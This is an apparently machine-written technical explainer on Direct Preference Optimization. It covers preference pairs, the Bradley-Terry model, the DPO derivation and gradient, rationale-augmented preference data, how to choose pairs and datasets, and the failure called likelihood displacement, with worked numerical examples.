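# Direct Preference Optimization and Related Algorithms, and How to Train Them with Rationales

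## Preference data, reward models and the missing reason

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer to be better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. Researchers have since developed a family of related algorithms. Some have changed the data instead of the algorithm by adding a rationale to each pair, which is a short text that explains why the better answer is better.

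### How a language model scores an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If the answer y to a prompt x consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

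The symbol π stands for the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers. Papers on preference training call this the policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning.

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Software adds the logarithms instead of multiplying (−0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, the natural logarithm of 0.36), because the product for a long answer can be too small for a standard 32-bit number to hold. At 0.6 per token, an answer of 300 tokens has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Each further token multiplies the probability by a factor below one, so a long answer is usually less probable than a short one, whatever its quality. At 0.6 per token, seven tokens give a log-probability of −3.6 and forty tokens give −20.4.

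A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then keeps generating text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and a series of dated events. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

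Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first part of that further training. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log π(y | x). It is 1.02 for the three-token answer above and would be zero only if the model gave that answer probability 1.

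SFT gives the model one answer to copy for each prompt, and its loss does not mark any answer as bad. According to Lambert, SFT updates the model token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses, pushes the model towards better responses and away from worse ones, and generalises far better across domains.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect pairs because comparing answers is easier than writing them. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, even if they couldn't write a clear one. Here is an invented pair, with a rationale added.

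| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Chosen answer | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| Rejected answer | Great question! Australia has so many wonderful cities to explore. Sydney, with its famous Opera House, was the national capital for many years, and Melbourne is a big favourite with visitors too, but nowadays the capital is actually Canberra. |
| Rationale | Both answers name Canberra, but the second also claims that Sydney used to be the national capital, which is false. The first answers the question and adds nothing untrue. |

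An ordinary preference dataset contains only the first three fields, which leave out much of what labelers provide. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early Anthropic interface in which a labeler converses with a model, picks one of two replies, and can add notes on the conversation. Labelers in that project graded their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but the training step reduced the grade to a single bit.

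"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the other one in its pair. As Lambert points out, both answers may be correct or both may be wrong. Some pairs have a clear basis for the preference. In mathematics, a developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. If a prompt sets a formal constraint, such as starting each sentence with the letter g, the chosen answer obeys it and the rejected one does not. But most pairs record a judgment of general quality, and those judgments have known biases. People favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, flattery of their views, and answers that merely begin well.

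### From comparisons to a reward

Most preference training relies on an old statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is as a reply to x, and the chance that one answer beats another depends on the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the short Canberra answer has a reward of 2.0 and the rambling one has 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 labelers in 100 would choose the short answer. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts.

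RLHF in its classic form uses this assumption in the second of three phases, which Rafailov and colleagues set out as follows.

First the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers, as above. Next the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each of many prompts, and labelers pick the better one. On these pairs the developer fits a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs one number in place of a next token. Writing y_w for the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss for one pair is

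−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

With a reward of 2.0 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.20. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

In the third phase the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because picking a token is a discrete step through which no gradient passes. The quantity to maximise has two parts:

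average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In words: draw answers from the policy, take for each the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and average. In a formula:

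KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Lambert uses this property to derive DPO in *Lecture 6*. The parameter β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the two answers about Canberra are the only possible ones, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference model gives each half the time.

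| Share of the short answer under the policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.70 | 0.19 | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| 99% | 1.985 | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.92 |

When β is 1, the policy scores best at a probability near 80 per cent, because raising it to 99 per cent adds more to the divergence penalty than to the reward. Lowering β to 0.1 shrinks the penalty enough that the near-certain policy scores higher.

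The training objective penalizes divergence from the reference model because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the reference model's, and its scores are reliable only on similar answers. A policy that diverges too far can produce text that reads badly but scores well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

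The procedure works, but the developer has to train several models and keep sampling from one of them while training it. DPO replaces the second and third phases with a single loss computed directly on the preference pairs. Lambert writes that in current practice, preference training of either kind comes after SFT and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that it mainly shapes style and the subtler preferences that nobody can write down as rules.

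### What a bare pair leaves open

Neither the reward model nor DPO changes what the pairs contain. In the Canberra pair, the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in at least three ways: it makes no false claim about Sydney, it has 6 words instead of 39, and it has no gushing opening. One reward model could penalize errors, another length and a third exclamation marks. All three would rank the pair correctly and, with suitable scaling, reach the same loss, so the data give no reason to prefer the one that penalizes errors.

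The difference appears on other prompts. For example, a model asked why the Moon has phases might produce two responses: an accurate paragraph and a short sentence that wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow. The reward model that penalises length scores the short sentence higher.

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument in general terms. A longer answer may win one comparison because it is comprehensive, and a shorter one may win the next because it is concise. People also choose the same answer for different reasons. A model trained only on the outcomes needs more data to learn what decided them, and may learn the wrong cue. Pooling different people's preferences adds another problem, because Bradley-Terry places all answers to a prompt on one scale. Under that model, if A usually beats B and B usually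 beats C, A must usually beat C, but Just and colleagues note that real preferences may not follow this pattern.

A single preference pair is ambiguous about why one answer won, but a larger dataset can help separate the possible reasons. For example, a dataset with many long answers that won and many short ones that lost is evidence against the hypothesis that labelers prefer short answers. However, more data helps only with cues that vary independently of quality. If labelers consistently favor long answers, additional pairs will repeat that bias. Length bias is one of the standard problems of RLHF.

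A rationale is another way to reduce the ambiguity. The one in the table mentions the false claim about Sydney but not length or tone, so it favours one of the three explanations. A labeler who was simply irritated by the chatter would have written a different but equally honest rationale for the same pair.

### Explanations as training data before DPO

Researchers were collecting reasons along with labels long before DPO. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a program to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They described the difficulty as one of credit assignment, because any of a review's thousands of features might account for its label, and a learner needs many examples to find out which ones do. So they had an annotator highlight the phrases that justified each label, about eight or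 nine per review.

To use the highlights, they made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 test reviews rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. Highlighting only half of the training reviews was enough to reach 91.7 per cent.

It is less clear whether this was worth the labour. Three of the four annotators timed took roughly twice as long to label and mark reasons as to label alone, and the other took more than four times as long. At a factor of two, annotating 800 reviews with highlights takes about as long as annotating 1,600 without, and the accuracies were 89.3 and 88.5 per cent respectively. The difference is small, and Zaidan and colleagues conceded that they had not shown extra rationales to help significantly more than extra documents.

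Their paper ends by proposing a method that resembles later work on preferences. It chooses the parameters that maximize the probability of the label multiplied by the probability of the rationale given the label. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) implemented this method, using both probabilities in training but only the first to classify new reviews. With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, accuracy rose from 70–73 per cent to 74–77 per cent.

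In that experiment, the part of the model that predicted highlights had to use the classifier's own weight for each word. If it could have learned directly that people tend to highlight a word like "great", it could have predicted the rationales perfectly well without changing the classifier. A hundred reviews supply a hundred labels but about 74,000 highlighting decisions, one for each word. At full weight, these decisions outweighed the labels and made classification worse, so Zaidan and Eisner had to scale the rationale part down to between 1/300 and 1/50 of its full weight.

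Large language models later made written explanations much easier to produce. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to give a label and a rationale for each training example, then trained much smaller T5 models on both. A tag before the input indicated which of the two the small model should produce. The loss was the label loss plus λ times the rationale loss, where λ is a fixed weight. After training, the small model could output the label alone, which avoided the delay of generating a rationale.

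As an alternative, they tried a single output with the rationale first and the label after it. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for a T5 model with 220 million parameters trained on the full datasets.

| Task | Labels only | Rationale and label in one output | Two separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 88.38 | 88.88 | 89.51 |
| ANLI (a harder version of the same task) | 43.58 | 43.50 | 49.58 |
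| CQA (commonsense questions) | 62.19 | 61.37 | 63.29 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 62.63 | 63.00 | 65.50 |

The gain from separate tasks was large on ANLI and modest on the other datasets, while the single output did worse than labels alone on two of the four. The savings in data were more striking. On e-SNLI, training with rationales on an eighth of the examples worked better than training without rationales on all of them. When a model with 20 billion parameters wrote the rationales instead of PaLM, the improvement was smaller on every dataset but did not disappear.

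These experiments all use tasks with a right answer, so a rationale explains why a label is correct. A preference rationale instead has to explain why one text was preferred to another, when either might be acceptable. Just and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring rationales into preference learning, but they start from the same product as the 2007 proposal, the probability of the preference multiplied by the probability of the rationale given that preference.

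## How DPO turns preference pairs into a loss

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, which is average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known formula that gives the best policy for any reward under this objective. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which a given policy is best. Substituting that reward into the loss for training a reward model turns it into a loss for training the policy.

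### The derivation

For a single prompt x, write the KL divergence as an average and combine it with the reward. The policy π should maximise

average over y drawn from π of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

average over y drawn from π of [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

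average over y drawn from π of log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This has the form of a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets. It isn't quite one yet, because that expression does not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its own sum solves the problem. The sum, known as the partition function, is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

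and the division yields a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise now equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy affects only the divergence, because Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the reward. The divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

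In the Canberra example, the two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.82. They add up to Z = 4.52, so the best policy gives the short answer about 82 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, that share rises to 99.99997 per cent.

No one can compute π* like this for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 300 tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

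r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The rewards of two answers to the same prompt contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π*, and to look for the parameters θ under which the recorded preferences are most probable. For one pair, the loss is

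−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Each logarithm here is a log-ratio, the log-probability of an answer under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Multiplying the log-ratio by β gives the answer's implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(margin), which is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output.

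DPO can represent any preferences that a separate Bradley-Terry reward model could, even though it drops Z(x). Two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of such reward functions contains exactly one that has the form β log(π/π_ref).

### What the derivation assumes

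The derivation needs the Bradley-Terry model to be true of the people or models that made the comparisons. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what the loss favours when it isn't. They suppose that the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises the loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

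DPO raises an answer's probability according to how much more often the answer is chosen than rejected, regardless of why it was preferred. If it is chosen four times as often as it is rejected, its probability is multiplied by 4 when β is 1 and by about a million when β is 0.1, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

The algebra also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A neural network is less flexible because its answers share parameters, so training on one answer changes the probability of others. Without shared parameters, the model couldn't learn anything about prompts outside the dataset. Pan and colleagues prove a theorem in which an answer that never appears in the pairs keeps the same probability. This can't hold exactly for a real network, but if the pairs contain no good answers, the loss still has no term that directly makes good answers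 more likely.

Finally, the reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, or the log-ratio is undefined. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every token some probability, but very small probabilities can still cause problems. *P²-DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination, claims that the gradient vanishes for a chosen answer that the reference model would almost never write. This is wrong at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference model and every log-ratio is zero, but it can happen later. Suppose a chosen answer of twenty tokens has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, and training raises the policy's log-probability to −150. With β = 0.1, this alone adds 5 to the margin and brings the gradient close to zero, although the policy still almost never writes the answer.

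### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of a loss describes how the loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β × σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The bracket sets the direction: a training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, gives to the wrong outcome. It is near 1 for a pair in the wrong order and near 0 for a pair that the policy already separates well, so training concentrates on the pairs it still gets wrong. β scales the whole step. (Anyone checking this against the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues should know that the two answers are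 swapped inside the logistic function there. The formula in their main text is correct.)

The weighting matters. As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model only to raise the log-probability of chosen answers and lower that of rejected ones, without the weight or a reference model. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They blame the unconstrained lowering of the rejected answers' log-probability, which has no lower limit.

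For a worked example, suppose that the reference model gives the short Canberra answer a log-probability of −3.6 and the long one −20.4, and that after some training the policy gives them −1.6 and −23.4. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. In other words, the policy gives the short answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the long one about a twentieth. With β = 0.1:

- the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5
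- the predicted preference for the chosen answer is σ(0.5) = 0.622
- the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474
- the gradient weight on each answer's log-probability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.622) = 0.038

Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.1, or lowering the rejected answer's by 0.1, would reduce the loss by about 0.0038.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
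|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.038 |

The top row shows the state of every pair before training, so a run whose first loss is far from 0.693 probably has a bug, such as the wrong reference model. The bottom row has the same loss as the worked example, even though the chosen answer's probability has fallen to less than a hundredth of its original value. This is likelihood displacement, one of the failures covered in the next section.

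The example also shows why the loss includes a reference model. Before training, the log-probabilities of the two answers already differ by 16.8, mostly because one answer is much longer. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes this initial difference and leaves only the change due to training.

### The training procedure

The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning. If the developer has the model that generated the answers in the pairs, training can start from that model. It is often unavailable when the dataset comes from someone else, and Rafailov and colleagues then fine-tune a model on the chosen answers. This makes answers like those in the dataset reasonably probable under the reference model, which brings it closer to the unknown model that generated them.

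The developer then makes two copies of the fine-tuned model, freezing one as the reference model and training the other as the policy. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so the developer can compute them once, store them, and keep only the policy in memory during training.

For each pair, the software computes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. Each is a sum over the tokens of the answer, including the token that ends it, because the derivation concerns the probability of the whole answer. An average per token would be a different algorithm. Prompt tokens do not belong in the sum. Including them would leave the margin as it was, since both answers follow the same prompt, but it would distort the separate log-ratios that the developer needs to watch. In pseudocode, the loss is

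```
ratio_chosen   = logp_policy[chosen]   - logp_ref[chosen]
ratio_rejected = logp_policy[rejected] - logp_ref[rejected]
margin = beta * (ratio_chosen - ratio_rejected)
loss   = -log_sigmoid(margin)
```

β determines how far the policy has to move to fit the same preferences. For a margin of 1.5, the two log-ratios must differ by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 15 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore gives the policy more room to change and, as Lambert warns, to over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and Pan and colleagues put common practice at 0.03 to 0.1. Lambert also notes that the dataset and β together fix how far the policy ends up from the reference model. Online reinforcement learning can adjust the penalty during a run, whereas a DPO developer who dislikes the result has to choose another β and train again.

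The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is usually very small. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and raised the rate gradually from zero to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. Small steps are safer because the DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset. It doesn't measure the KL divergence on text that the policy itself would write, so large steps can damage the model elsewhere without affecting the loss.

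One pass through the data, called an epoch, is a sensible default. Each pair carries a single label, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so further passes mostly push apart answers the model already orders correctly. In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO reach its best performance fairly early and then decline slightly, and they wondered whether this was over-optimisation.

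During training, the developer should record the margin and both log-ratios, preferably on held-out pairs. The margin shows whether the policy is learning the preferences, but the separate log-ratios are needed to tell whether it does so by making chosen answers more probable or only by making rejected ones even less probable.

### The first experiments

The experiments in the original paper are now mainly of historical interest. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged most of the answers. But the designs are still a useful guide to what DPO needs to work. Rafailov and colleagues tested three tasks.

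In the sentiment task, a model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each pair. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure both the reward each method achieved and its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

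The summarisation task used Reddit posts and human judgments from an earlier project. All methods started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At their best sampling temperatures, DPO won about 61 per cent of the comparisons and PPO about 57 per cent. Temperature controls how random the output is. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's held up much better. The team had hardly tuned DPO's β. They also tested the same models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training. There, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

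GPT-4's verdicts depended on the wording of its instructions. When people compared summaries from DPO and PPO, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time when told to value conciseness, but only 47 per cent of the time under simpler instructions without that request, which would have reversed the result. People agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time, and GPT-4's choices matched people's 67 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the wording.

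For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. No fine-tuned starting model existed, so they first trained on the chosen answers. When GPT-4 judged the results, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the chosen answers in the test set. It did about as well as a method that uses much more compute, generating 128 answers to every prompt and returning the one with the highest reward. The team used that method as a rough substitute for PPO because the only PPO model available performed no better than the base model under any setting they tried, which ruled out a proper comparison.

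The paper appeared in May 2023, and Lambert recalls that others didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until about the autumn.

### Who judges, and who writes the answers

A developer who builds new preference pairs has to choose a judge. People are slow and expensive, and the 65 per cent agreement on summaries suggests that their judgements of close pairs are noisy. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that standard DPO assumes all annotators have the same preferences, which skews the model towards the majority. Reward models and prompted language models can label far more pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. However, a model judge's biases carry over into its labels. With the simple instructions, for example, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Automatic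 tests are better judges where they can decide the result, as with mathematics or code.

The answers can come from the policy itself or from other models. The original paper samples both answers from the reference model, which makes them on-policy data at the start of training. A recent example is *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on agents that carry out long research tasks. It ran the fine-tuned model several times on each task, scored the attempts and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. It kept only pairs in which the chosen attempt scored strictly higher, which left about 21,000.

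When the answers are on-policy, the rejected ones contain mistakes that the model really makes. This is useful because teaching a model to avoid errors it would never make achieves little. However, the chosen answers can only be as good as the model's own samples, so it may be worth including answers from a stronger model.

Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from other sources, then replaced 10 or 20 per cent of the data with on-policy answers. They measured the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares two models' answers to 805 questions. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. With high-quality chosen answers, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent when a tenth of the data was on-policy. With low-quality chosen answers, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent. Doubling the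 on-policy share to 20 per cent brought no further gain in either case. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by about two points in the high-quality case. The researchers stopped at 20 per cent because earlier work had found that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

### How far apart the two answers should be

A common way to build preference pairs is to sample five answers from the policy, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, ACL 2025) found that performance fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, even though the best of 200 answers is better than the best of five.

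To find out why, they took four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Mistral families and generated 200 answers to each prompt. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ (here not the logistic function) of the rewards for each prompt's answers. They then picked seven answers per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained each model separately on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair and compared the resulting 84 policies on AlpacaEval 2.

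Training worked best when the chosen answer was the highest-scoring one or the one at μ + 2σ, and when the rejected answer was the one at μ − 2σ rather than the lowest-scoring of the 200. With the pair μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18 per cent, about three points higher than with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ, a much narrower gap, gave only 34.63 per cent. All 84 policies did at least as well as the model they started from.

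The training losses suggest an explanation. Of the six kinds of pairs that Xiao and colleagues tracked, pairs of the best and worst answers gave the lowest loss but not the best model, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The gradient formula is consistent with this. An extremely bad answer is easy to separate from a good one, so the margin grows quickly, the weight shrinks, and the pair soon adds almost nothing more to training.

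For practical use, they recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples and choosing the best of as many samples as one can generate. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for μ − 2σ. For normally distributed rewards, it would on average be only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the worst of 200 would be about 2.7 below. The rule works anyway, so the rejected sample's exact position probably matters less than avoiding near-ties and outliers.

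The gain is also modest for the amount of sampling required. With 400 samples per prompt, the rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 49.1 per cent, against 42.0 for pairing the best and worst of the 400. But Meng, Xia and Chen had already reported 48.2 per cent for DPO with the ordinary recipe and five samples per prompt, so the rule used eighty times as many samples to gain less than one point.

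Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the chosen answer's quality separately from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. They graded answers with a large reward model and built datasets in which one of the two varied while the other stayed roughly constant. Better chosen answers raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. A wider gap appeared to raise it by 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen answers in the wide-gap datasets were also somewhat better. When the team kept the chosen answers identical and changed only the rejected ones, the wider gap raised the win rate by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

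This is consistent with the steep loss Xiao and colleagues found with narrow gaps. When the chosen and rejected answers are almost equally good, the ratio π_w/π_l is close to 1 and there is little to learn. Once the difference is clear, improving the chosen answer helps more than making the rejected one worse.

Pan and colleagues go further and argue that DPO can come close to plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Their proof is approximate and assumes that β is small, the chosen answers are fixed, and the current policy keeps generating new rejected answers. In their experiment on the UltraFeedback dataset, DPO with these rejected answers reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6 per cent, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 35.8. On a smaller dataset the figures were 19.0 and 18.7. But in the Reddit experiment of 2023, fine-tuning on the chosen summaries did not improve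 the model significantly, while DPO did well. The source of the answers may explain the difference. The Reddit summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, so copying the better ones could teach it little, whereas Pan and colleagues used the best of several answers from different models. If so, the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters most when the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write.

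### What is in the open datasets

Many developers use existing preference pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues compared five open datasets under identical training conditions in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026). They trained eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on 14 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. Two of the models had the following average scores, in per cent:

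| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO (a dataset named after an algorithm) | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix (their own selection) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The choice of dataset made a difference of more than three points for Llama, even without UltraMix. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, a specialised dataset, raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.93 to 70.68 per cent, but lowered its score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05.

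Djuhera and colleagues then scored both answers of every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its rankings matched only 70 to 80 per cent of the labels. The match was closer in Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise than a difference in general quality. Where the two differ, either the label or the reward model may be wrong, or the answers may be nearly equal. In HelpSteer, many of the score differences were close to zero. Such pairs are a problem for DPO because the loss treats a near-tie exactly like a clear win.

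To build UltraMix, the team tried to filter weak data out of all five datasets. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a task above the lowest level of difficulty, and a chosen answer that the reward model scored fairly high and above the rejected one. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. This version barely beat TuluDPO on Llama, with an average of 54.16 against 53.96, and did worse on instruction following and code. The filters had removed too many useful examples of those tasks. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, raised the average to 56.04.

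The final set of 190,000 pairs is 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO, yet all eight models averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it. The comparison somewhat favors UltraMix, because the team decided what to add after seeing where the earlier version fell short on the same benchmarks. The practical lesson for a developer with a borrowed dataset is to score both answers with an independent reward model before training, inspect the pairs where the scores contradict the label, and check that filtering does not remove whole kinds of task.

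## How DPO training goes wrong and how to detect it

The DPO loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse, so a developer who watches only the loss curve will miss all the failures below.

### Likelihood displacement

The worked example ended with log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, giving a loss of 0.474. Suppose another run ends with −5 and −15. The policy now gives the chosen answer only about 1/150 of its original probability. But the run looks better judged by its loss, because the rejected answer's probability has fallen even more. With β = 0.1, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313.

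*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

The DPO loss makes this outcome easy to reach. The short Canberra answer starts with a log-probability of −3.6, and a log-probability cannot exceed zero, so its log-ratio can rise by 3.6 at most. That adds 0.36 to the margin and lowers the loss only to 0.53. Any further reduction has to come from the rejected answer, whose log-probability has no lower limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero minimises the DPO loss, whatever happens to the chosen one. To see the trend clearly, they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. Both log-probabilities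 fell, and the rejected one fell faster.

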